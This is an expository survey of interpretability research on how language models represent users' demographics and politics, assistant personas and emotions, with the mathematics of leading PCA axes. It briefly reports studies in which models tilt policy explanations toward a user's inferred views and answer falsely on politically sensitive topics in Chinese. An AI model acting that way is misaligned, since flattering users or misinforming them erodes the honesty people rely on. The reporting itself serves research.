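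Chatbot users rarely state their age, sex or politics, but their messages may reveal these details. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, which suggested that the model builds a detailed picture of the user.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) compared these probes with a classifier that has no access to the model and only counts words and short phrases in the conversation. The classifier was right 92 to 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues had used conversations in which a language model played a user with a given attribute, and the text made the attribute obvious. The words alone are enough to explain the probes' success, so although the model may well represent its users, these conversations can't show that it does.

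Garg proposes reading every probe's score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied the formula to probes that tell true statements from false ones. When researchers trained such probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations, the accuracy was 0.97. A word-counting classifier trained and tested in the same way managed only 0.49, because the wording of one set is no guide to the other. With a ceiling of 1, the probe recovers (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of what there was to gain. Tests on a different kind of material are more convincing for this reason, and the same argument favours Kim and colleagues' result for news outlets over their result for politicians. Tam's probe would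 benefit from a comparison with word counts. (The poor results in the first layers are no substitute, since the activations at the last word have taken in little of the rest of the tweet by then.)

Real conversations reveal much less about users' demographics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used chatbot conversations with people who had reported their own demographic details. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess these details for users in a collection of about 8,000 conversations. Its scores are in effect percentages of correct answers.

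| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple guess only on English proficiency and gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, keeping each person's conversations together when splitting the data. In the later layers, the probes usually did better than guessing, but not by much. For two equally common groups, the best score was about 70 out of 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

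The models' advice nevertheless varied with the conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of each conversation. The recommended salary differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but the averages for the most distant demographic groups never differed by more than $571. The topic of the conversation predicted the recommendation much better than the user's demographic group did. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher recommendations, and people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower figures, so a model can treat two groups differently without representing either.

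In some cases the internal representation does seem to affect the model's output. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". It reports that the size of a signal in certain layers correlates with how much such cues change the model's recommendations, and that suppressing the signal reduces the change.

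A model can also infer people's politics from their conversations about other things, if it has enough text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts by 3,511 Debate.org users and about 2,000 Reddit users. The Debate.org users had named their party, and the researchers inferred the Reddit users' party from their popularity in r/Conservative or r/democrats. The model guessed the writer's party from each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the most confident guesses for each person. They report accuracy as F1 scores, on which random guessing gets about 0.5 here.

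GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit when it inferred users' politics only from texts in non-political categories. A single Reddit text gave 0.606, so most of the accuracy came from combining weak clues, as it did with Facebook Likes. Religion was the most revealing non-political subject on Debate.org, at 0.742, and science and health were close to 0.7. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan communities, and people with milder views would probably be harder to classify. Lee and colleagues prompted the models instead of probing them, so the results show what a model can infer when asked, not what it represents during an ordinary chat.

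In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use. Over two weeks, 38 students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions on average. Two models then described each student's personality and political views from the full chat history, and the students rated the descriptions. The models did better on personality than on politics, where they declined to guess much more often. Students found the political description at least roughly right in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

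Jain and colleagues think the students' questions, which were mostly about coursework, writing and everyday life, revealed more about personality than about politics. The way they measured accuracy may also have favoured personality, because people easily agree with a flattering paragraph about how they handle conflict, whereas a conservative will immediately notice being described as a liberal.

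The students also rated explanations of ten policy issues, which the models had written either with or without access to the student's history. The explanations moved towards the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had inferred those views correctly, but access to the history did not by itself bring them closer.

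## Characters and emotions inside language models

Unlike the probes in the previous section, which needed labels such as NOMINATE scores, PCA needs no labels. Researchers still have to decide what to compare, such as which characters a model should play or which emotions it should read about, and PCA can only find differences that appear in the resulting data.

### Averaging the activations for 275 characters

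In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three assistant models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters. They compiled the list of characters with help from Claude Sonnet 4, and it included editors and consultants as well as bards, ghosts and hives.

Each model played every character in turn, answering the same 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and Lu and colleagues dropped those that weren't. For each character, they averaged the middle layer's activations over all the words of the remaining answers. Because the questions were the same for every character, differences between the averages should come mainly from the characters.

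Sometimes a model took on features of a character but still described itself as an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged these answers separately, so one character could have two rows in a model's table. The tables had 377 to 463 rows, depending on the model.

PCA needed 4 components to account for 70% of the variation between rows in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or bohemian characters (bard, trickster, ghost) to sober professionals (reviewer, analyst, consultant). The characters' alignments with this component correlated above 0.92 between any two models.

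Later components were less similar across the models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers and amateurs, and the two models' versions correlated at 0.89. Gemma's second component ran from informal characters to systematic ones and correlated below 0.61 with the other two. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either.

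### Why the first component looks like an assistant

Lu and colleagues also recorded each model's activations when it answered the questions as its default assistant. On the first component, the assistant lay within 3% of the professional end of the characters' range. It was much nearer the middle on the other nine of the top ten components. The researchers therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the assistant.

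The half-played characters may have strengthened this axis. At least 102 characters in one model, and 188 in another, must have had two rows each, one from answers where the model still called itself an AI. Some of the variation between rows therefore reflects how far the model left its assistant role, regardless of the character.

For later experiments, Lu and colleagues calculated an "assistant axis" by subtracting the average for all fully played characters from the average for the default assistant. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in each model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.) The two directions are clearly related but not interchangeable. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, because the first component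 may not always match the assistant.

The first component explains the most variation among characters, but it may not explain the most variation in ordinary conversation. Across 18,777 assistant responses from a collection of real chats, the components of role space together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, so the first component alone must account for less. Most of the remaining variation probably reflects the responses' topics and wording.

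Lu and colleagues also gave the assistant version's answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the assistant version, so training on ordinary text seems to be enough to produce the axes. But the base model was reading finished answers, in which a bard already sounds different from a consultant. Running the same PCA on word counts would show how much of the axes can be recovered from word choice alone.

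*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for four character traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. Directions taken from the base model could still steer the finished assistant.

### The assistant in 31 languages

All of these characters spoke English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the subtraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using translations of 30 of the characters and 50 of the questions. The smaller sample made little difference in English, where the resulting axis had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one.

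Across the other 30 languages, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886. With this much noise between runs, identical Swahili and English axes would still have a measured similarity of about √(0.886 × 0.969), or 0.93. Correcting for the noise raises the Swahili figure only from 0.378 to about 0.41, so noise explains little of the difference between the two axes.

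Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one (the rank correlation was 0.774). The average similarity was 0.846 for languages with a lot of web text and 0.577 for those with very little. Translation errors may account for some of this trend, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, no human checked them, and it probably makes more errors in rarer languages. Qwen also stayed fully in character less often in those languages (38% of answers, compared with 82%), although the trend remained when Yoo and colleagues included every answer.

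Chinese is the main exception, even though it has a large share of web text and Qwen's developer is Chinese. The Chinese axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one. Its average similarity to the other 29 languages was 0.51, compared with 0.79 among those languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-language assistant is defined partly by following rules, since Qwen3 models refuse or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese, but they did not test this explanation.

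### A different list gives a different leading axis

Gemma, Qwen and Llama all played the same characters, so their agreement cannot show that the first component would also appear with different characters. The base model processed text by those characters too, and Yoo and colleagues drew their 30 characters from the same list.

A made-up example shows how much the list of characters can matter. Suppose a model's activations differ by 10 units between realistic and fantastical characters and, in a perpendicular direction, by 6 units between individuals and institutions. If a fraction *p* of the characters is on one side of a difference of size *d*, the variance along that direction is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². Here are two lists of 100 characters. The two properties are unrelated within each list.

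| | Fantastical characters | Institutions | Variance from fantasy | Variance from institutions | Share of the leading axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 50 | 10 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 3.24 | Fantasy, 89% |
| List B | 4 | 50 | 0.04 × 0.96 × 100 = 3.84 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 36 = 9 | Institutions, 70% |

The model is the same in both rows, but the leading axis changes because the list does.

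Real models gave a very similar result. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Lu and colleagues' 240 questions with 75 new roles. They graded the roles by social scale, from individuals (a worried parent) through organisations (a hospital administrator) to nations and global bodies (the president of the World Bank). The first component now followed social scale. It accounted for 52.6% of the variation between roles in Qwen3-8B, and its similarity to the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles was 0.972.

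Qin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues had used, and the first component again followed social scale, accounting for 46.0% of the variation. They report the social-scale direction's similarity to the assistant axis for two smaller models, where it was only 0.23 and 0.35. The default assistant lay around the level of organisations in Qwen3-8B and of institutions in Llama 3.1 8B, and so was no longer at one end.

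| List | One end of the first component | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 275 characters | Bard, trickster, ghost | Reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Lu and colleagues, 240 traits | Flippant, mercurial, bitter | Conscientious, methodical, calm |
| Qin and colleagues, 75 roles | Individuals | Nations and global bodies |

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose eight deceptive characters, seven honest ones and a default assistant. Their first component separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones.

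The second row of the table shows how Lu and colleagues checked their result by having the models display 240 traits instead of playing characters. The first component again had assistant-like qualities at one end, so the result doesn't depend on having the models play characters. The check is limited because Claude Sonnet 4 helped write both the character and trait lists, and because an axis from calm and conscientious to petty and bitter also resembles the evaluation factor in personality adjectives. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set of characters is probably incomplete.

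It would be better to use characters collected for another purpose. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, took about 1,500 short descriptions of people and 500 literary characters from existing collections. They estimated how many independent directions the characters vary in locally, and found between 15 and 23 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did not try to name a first axis.

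Xu and colleagues also found that straight lines describe this space imperfectly. In one test, they paired each character with one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similar character was closer by the ordinary distance between activations 62.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 68.2% when they measured distance along paths through neighbouring characters and gave more weight to rare kinds of difference. Even this curved measure failed on almost a third of the comparisons, which they had chosen to be clear-cut.

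### The circle of emotions

The circumplex model, proposed by the psychologist James Russell in 1980, gives a specific pattern to look for in emotions. It places feelings around a circle, with one axis for valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and another for arousal, from calm to activated. *Effects of affective priming through music on the use of emotion words* notes that Russell placed 28 states in this space. *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen* explains that neighbours on the circle feel similar and states across from each other are opposites. For example, excitement is pleasant and activated, while sadness is unpleasant and fairly calm.

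Even psychology has alternatives to the valence and arousal axes. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes a later version that rotates them by 45 degrees within the same circle, so that one runs from excited to sluggish and the other from distressed to relaxed. *Ousiometrics* instead proposes power, danger and structure as the basic dimensions of word meaning. A good fit to valence and arousal therefore does not rule out other descriptions of the same positions, as with the rotated four-person table.

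### Reading 205,200 stories

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method and repeats it on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Without naming the emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Hollowell checked 300 of the new stories and found that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

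Hollowell then ran the stories through the model. For each emotion, he averaged the activations from the 50th word or word fragment onwards and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. He also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, then ran PCA on the result.

The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variation between emotions, compared with about 27% in Claude. It ran from terrified and hysterical to optimistic, kind and cheerful. The second accounted for 13.4%, compared with about 14% in Claude, and ran from nostalgic and serene to playful and outraged. Hollowell checked the labels by correlating the components with ratings people gave 45 of the words in the 1970s.

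van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, ran a smaller version of the experiment on two open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus-8B. Each wrote nine stories per emotion, and each read both sets. The table gives the correlations with human ratings. The last four rows use a newer set of ratings and report the layer with the highest correlation.

| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
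|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Valence is strong in every row. Arousal depends heavily on which model wrote the stories, and it is stronger in both open models when they read Gemma's. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. If so, the weak arousal axis in Apertus's stories may reflect the stories more than the model that read them.

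The layer also matters. When Gemma 4 E4B read Apertus's stories, the first component's correlation with valence fell from its peak to almost zero within a few layers. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed, so the model probably still encoded valence, but the first component no longer measured it.

Part of the pattern is already present in the words of the stories. Hollowell averaged Gemma 2's fixed word embeddings for the same texts, before any layer had processed them, and ran the analysis again. The first component correlated with valence at 0.48, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.18, so arousal depends much more on what the network's layers compute.

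### Checks on the choice of emotion words

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the correlation of 0.67, because the result depends on using the full list of 171 words. When he repeated the PCA with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The valence result persisted when the number of words changed.

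This may be because the second and third components account for similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, so a modest change to the list can rotate them into each other. At the layer Hollowell analysed, the best combination of the two correlates with arousal at 0.75, more strongly than the second component alone.

This also explains an apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used existing texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions and found no single component that matched arousal well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words, while the best single component for arousal reached 0.54 with its arousal ratings. Hollowell's random sets of 27 show that a list of this length is enough to produce the weaker result for arousal.

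He also tested whether the list of emotion words made the model appear negative. On the first component, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative side. Based on human ratings, which were suitable for 161 of the words, 101 of those should be on the negative side, but only 88 are, so the negative tilt comes from the word list.

Another of his checks is less informative than it looks. He measured how strongly each emotion's direction was active at every word of 723 other documents. Emotions with more similar directions tended to have more similar patterns of activity across those words, with a correlation of 0.907. But similar directions give similar readings on almost any text. Even random activations would produce a correlation of nearly 1 if they varied equally in all directions. The check also uses the same 171 emotions, so it can't show what another list would have produced.

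A list with few pleasant words would be a harder test, because valence can account for a lot of variation only if the list contains both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. In a list of 50 kinds of distress, differences between fear, grief and anger might well account for the most variation.

### Is it really a circle?

Sun and colleagues also tested the circular shape directly. They combined several components into one axis that best predicted valence and another that best predicted arousal. For the 27 emotions used to fit the axes, the correlations were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. On 44,728 single words with human ratings, the correlations peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Single words are a hard test because the arousal a word conveys often depends on its context, but the drop for arousal is large.

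They then placed the 27 emotions on the two axes, fitted a circle and divided the emotions' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would give an infinite ratio. The results were 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would give 2.83, so only Llama's figure is much evidence of a ring. The emotions lie in sensible directions from the centre, with joy opposite sadness, but this could be true of a disc too.

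Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a different, U-shaped curve using emotion classification tasks. In their models, strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tended towards high arousal.

### Emotions in pictures

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to three models that process both text and images. The study used six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and seven sources: three sets of stories, two collections of real faces, and computer-generated portraits and scenes.

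The first component accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation between emotions. Six emotion averages can produce at most five components, so each would account for 20% on average. The first component matched human valence ratings fairly consistently across the sources, but the second component's match with arousal varied much more. With only six emotions, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual significance threshold.

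Xing and colleagues compared the effects of changing the model and changing the source material by measuring how similarly the six emotions were arranged. The median correlation between arrangements was 0.95 for the same source in different models and 0.66 for different sources in the same model. One collection of faces accounted for much of the largest change, because it placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger than most other sources did.

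## Why a shared trait becomes a leading axis

The human traits that became leading axes in the preceding sections usually had a modest effect on a very large number of behaviours. The correlations between those behaviours add up to a large pattern, and a model with limited capacity and training time captures the largest pattern first.

### Breadth beats strength

Suppose *p* behaviours each have a variance of 1 and all correlate with one another at *r*. Add up a person's *p* scores and divide by √*p*, so that the squared weights sum to 1. The variance of the result is the sum of all the entries in the table of correlations, divided by *p*. That table contains *p* ones and *p*(*p* − 1) entries equal to *r*, so

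size of the first axis = 1 + (*p* − 1)*r*

Each of the other axes has a size of 1 − *r*, and all the sizes together add up to *p*. (If a behaviour correlates negatively with the rest, reverse its sign first.)

Twenty behaviours that all correlate with each other at 0.3 give a first axis with a size of 6.7 out of a total of 20, while the other nineteen axes have a size of 0.7 each. Two behaviours that correlate at 0.9 give a first axis with a size of only 1.9, and even a perfect correlation would give 2.

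| Number of behaviours | Correlation between them | Size of the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 91 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 21.0 |

Facebook Likes contain many weak clues to traits such as ideology and age, which suggests that these traits tend to resemble the lower rows. The last row describes a trait that correlates at 0.2 with each of 500 behaviours. If nothing else connects the behaviours, they correlate with one another at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The trait accounts for only 4% of the variation in each behaviour, yet its axis is 22 times the size of any other.

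The axis still accounts for only 4.2% of the total variance. As the number of behaviours grows, this share settles near *r*, but the variance along the axis keeps growing relative to that along any other. An axis can therefore account for a small share of the total variance and still account for much more than any other axis.

The formula holds whatever makes the behaviours correlate, so a large first axis is not by itself evidence of a trait.

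### Limited capacity keeps the largest axes

If one table contains both the twenty weakly related behaviours and the strongly related pair, and the two groups are unrelated to each other, the axes have sizes of 6.7, 1.9, 0.7 (nineteen times) and 0.1, for a total of 22. A model that can give each person only one number should use it to describe the group of twenty, which leaves 15.3 units of variation unexplained, rather than the pair, which would leave 20.1. A second number should describe the pair, and a third would explain only 0.7 units more.

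The Eckart–Young theorem, published in 1936, states that when each row and column is described by *k* numbers, keeping the *k* largest SVD axes gives the smallest total squared error. The remaining error is the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped axes. An axis's singular value is the square root of the sum of squares it accounts for. In the four-person table, the two axes account for 12 and 4, so their singular values are 3.46 and 2, and keeping only the first leaves an error of 4.

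The theorem applies to complete tables in which every cell counts equally, and the result depends on what the cells contain. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared ways of producing word embeddings from two billion words of Wikipedia. Ordinary word2vec solved 68.0% of a set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Embeddings made from the largest axes of the PMI table solved only 8.4%, even though word2vec would reproduce PMI if it had unlimited capacity. They did poorly because PMI is hugely negative for words that almost never occur together, so those pairs dominate the squared error.

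Karkada and colleagues got much closer with a different table. Each cell holds the difference between a pair's actual count and the count expected by chance, divided by the average of the two counts. In the earlier "nurse" example, "she" had an actual count of 40 and an expected count of 10, so its cell holds 30/25 = 1.2. "He" had an actual count of 10 and an expected count of 20, so its cell holds −10/15 = −0.67. A pair that never occurs gets −2, however common its words are. Using only the largest axes of this table, they solved 66.3% of the analogies.

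### Penalties remove small axes too

A model may have room for many axes and still drop the small ones, because of the penalty on large numbers that the film recommender and X's model both use. Take an axis with singular value *d* in the data. The model represents it as *a* × *b*, where *a* scales the people's numbers and *b* the items'. To produce an axis of size *s* as cheaply as possible, the model sets *a* and *b* both to √*s*, so the penalty (λ/2)(*a*² + *b*²) comes to λ*s*. The model then has to minimise

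½(*d* − *s*)² + λ*s*

The minimum is at *s* = *d* − λ, or at 0 if *d* is smaller than λ. *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices* (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2009) applies this rule to all the axes of a table at once, subtracting λ from every singular value and setting any negative results to zero. For a table with missing cells, such as the Netflix ratings, the paper's algorithm fills the gaps with its current predictions, applies the rule, and repeats until the predictions settle.

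The effect depends on multiplying two matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) compares a penalised product of two matrices with a single penalised matrix, whose singular values would all shrink by the same proportion. The table shows both rules applied to an example from the paper, with λ = 0.4.

| Singular value in the data | After the penalty, product of two matrices | After the penalty, single matrix |
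|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

In the middle column, two axes disappear and the leading axis's share of the sum of squares rises from 45% to 64%. In the last column, its share stays at 45%.

Language models also multiply learned matrices together, in their attention layers. Developers commonly train them with weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this reduces the number of axes in the matrix products, and saw signs of it in the published weights of Llama 2. It can also make a language model worse, so some of the weak axes it removes must be useful. (These are axes of the model's weights. Nobody has shown that they correspond to traits of people.)

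### Larger axes come first in training

Training starts with small random numbers, called weights, and gradually improves them. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out the order in which a simple linear network with two layers of weights learns the axes of its data. A linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results.

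For an axis with singular value *s*, the network's current version is again a product *a* × *b*, and the error is *s* − *ab*. Each training step changes *a* in proportion to (*s* − *ab*) × *b*, and *b* in proportion to (*s* − *ab*) × *a*. The film recommender's updates have the same form. While *a* and *b* are tiny, *ab* is negligible, so each grows at a rate of *s* times the other. This is exponential growth, and a larger *s* makes it faster. The time needed to learn the axis is approximately

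time = (τ/*s*) × ln(*s*/ε)

where ε is the axis's starting size and τ depends on the speed of training. In the table with 22 behaviours, the singular values are proportional to √6.7, √1.9 and √0.7. With ε at 0.001 and τ at 1, the network learns the broad axis by time 3.0, the pair's axis by 5.2 and the small ones by 8.0.

A half-trained network has therefore learned the broad distinctions but not the narrow ones. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learned to separate animals from plants before it learned to separate birds from fish, so its estimate of the probability that a salmon can fly rose for a while. A half-trained model of Congress would presumably make a similar mistake, predicting that a member who usually votes with the party will also do so on the one issue where they dissent.

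The order disappears in a network with a single layer of weights, which learns all axes at nearly the same speed. Even with two layers, the result requires small starting weights, slow training and uncorrelated inputs. With enough training, the network learns every axis it has room for, so the order matters most when training stops early or capacity runs out.

### From linear networks to words

Three papers from 2025 bring the result closer to language. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that matrix factorization with small enough initial values passes close to the best one-axis approximation, then the best two-axis one, and so on. The closer two neighbouring singular values are, the smaller the initial values must be to keep these stages separate.

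Karkada and colleagues found the same stepwise learning in a simplified version of word2vec. The simplified model solved 65.1% of the analogies, close to word2vec's 68.0%, and its axes were very similar to word2vec's. The largest axes corresponded to biography (with names such as Jones and Scott), government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia rather than human traits.

Contrasts such as "man" minus "woman" combined a handful of the larger axes rather than lying along any single one. Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025) describe a similar pattern in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Analogies work to some extent with only the top axes, then improve and level off as more are added. They still work when every word pair that expresses the relation, such as "king" and "queen", is removed from the training text. This helps explain how gender can be easy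 to read from a word embedding while accounting for less than 1% of its variation.

For models that predict the next word, Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive a learning time proportional to 1/*s*. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It could tell animals from plants after 20 passes through the data, but needed 40 to 200 for finer groups such as things that live in water. In ordinary text, single axes often had no clear meaning, but combining the signs of the top five to seven axes gave recognisable groups, many grammatical, such as past-tense verbs.

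All three results depend on simplifications.

| Work | What it models | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* | Matrix factorization | Very small starting numbers; continuous training instead of separate steps |
| Karkada and colleagues | word2vec | An approximate error formula; special weights for word pairs; one list per word instead of two; small starting numbers; continuous training on the whole text at once |
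| Zhao and Thrampoulidis | Next-word prediction | Squared error; freely chosen numbers for each context; lists at least as long as the vocabulary; small starting numbers |

The conditions for next-word prediction are the furthest from practice. They assume freely chosen contexts, and real language models also use a different error formula and usually represent each word with far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words.

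Measurements of full-sized models also show a less orderly process. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, through training. The activations first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread over two to three times as many, and later concentrated again along the main ones. If training simply added one axis after another, the number of directions in use would only rise. "Largest first" therefore describes simple models well but is at best a rough guide to large ones.

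### How many people it takes

Chance also makes some axes look larger than others. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 people and 500 unrelated items, each with a variance of 1. Every axis has a true size of 1, but the measured sizes range from about 0.09 to 2.91. Someone who looked only at the largest could easily believe the data contain a pattern.

Now add a real axis whose size exceeds that of the noise by *t*. In the standard noise model, with *p* items and *n* people, it stands out from the chance axes only if

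*t* > √(*p*/*n*)

With 500 items and 1,000 people, the threshold is 0.71. An axis with *t* = 1.5 stands out from the noise, with a measured size of about 3.3, but one with *t* = 0.5 can't be distinguished from it. Rearranging the formula gives *n* > *p*/*t*², so finding an axis with *t* = 0.5 among 1,000 items requires more than 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 people.

If the trait affects all 1,000 items equally, *t* = 0.5 means that any two of them correlate at just 0.0005. Detecting a correlation that small between two particular items would take about 16 million people. PCA needs only a few thousand because it pools evidence from almost half a million pairs of items.

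Just above the threshold, the measured axis is a poor match for the true one. The table shows their cosine similarity for 1,000 items and *t* = 0.5, calculated for large data tables. The last column shows the similarity that a researcher who knew everyone's exact trait score could get by averaging people's answers, weighted by those scores.

| Number of people | PCA without labels | Weighted average with labels |
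|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 40,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With 2,000 people, PCA finds nothing, while the labels already give a useful direction. A trait can thus be decodable in data where no unsupervised axis resembles it. (Even someone who knew the true direction could not place individuals precisely, since positions along it would correlate with the trait at only 0.58.)

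Breadth helps again here. Saxe and colleagues give a threshold for a group of items that share a set of features, which can also describe a group of people who share a set of preferences:

coherence = signal × (people in group × items they favour) / √(all people × all items)

signal = (*f* − *g*)² / (*g*(1 − *g*))

Here *f* is how often group members choose the favoured items, and *g* is how often anyone makes any other choice. A network learns the group only if the group's coherence is above 1. With 1,000 people, 1,600 items and a *g* of 50%, a group of 40 people who favour 40 items must choose those items more than 94% of the time. A group of 400 people who favour 400 items must choose them only a little over 54% of the time.

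Below the threshold for *t*, the top axis in the data is essentially unrelated to the true one. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), no other method can find the true axis if it is equally likely to point in any direction. But if the trait affects only a few items, methods designed for that case can still find it.

The main axis in Congress is far above the threshold. In the House table of 1999–2000, with 440 members and 1,073 roll calls, the threshold is 1.56, and *t* would be about 460 even if votes correlated at only 0.3. Real tables don't fit the noise model exactly, because some items are noisier than others and the noise may not follow a bell curve. So *Mathematics of Data Science* also describes a check that shuffles each column of the table and keeps only the axes that are larger than any in the shuffled version.

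### Why a text predictor infers its author

Language models are usually trained on text without author labels. But the next word depends partly on the author, so earlier words that reveal something about the author also help to predict later ones.

Suppose there are two types of author, A and B. The best possible prediction is a weighted average:

P(next word) = P(A given the words so far) × P(next word if A) + P(B given the words so far) × P(next word if B)

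The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each word multiplies the odds of A against B by how many times more likely A is to use it than B is. If the odds start out even and twenty words each favour A by 1.2 to 1, the odds become 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, which gives A a probability of 97%. If A would use some word 3% of the time and B would use it 1% of the time, the best estimate of that word's probability rises from 2% to 2.95%.

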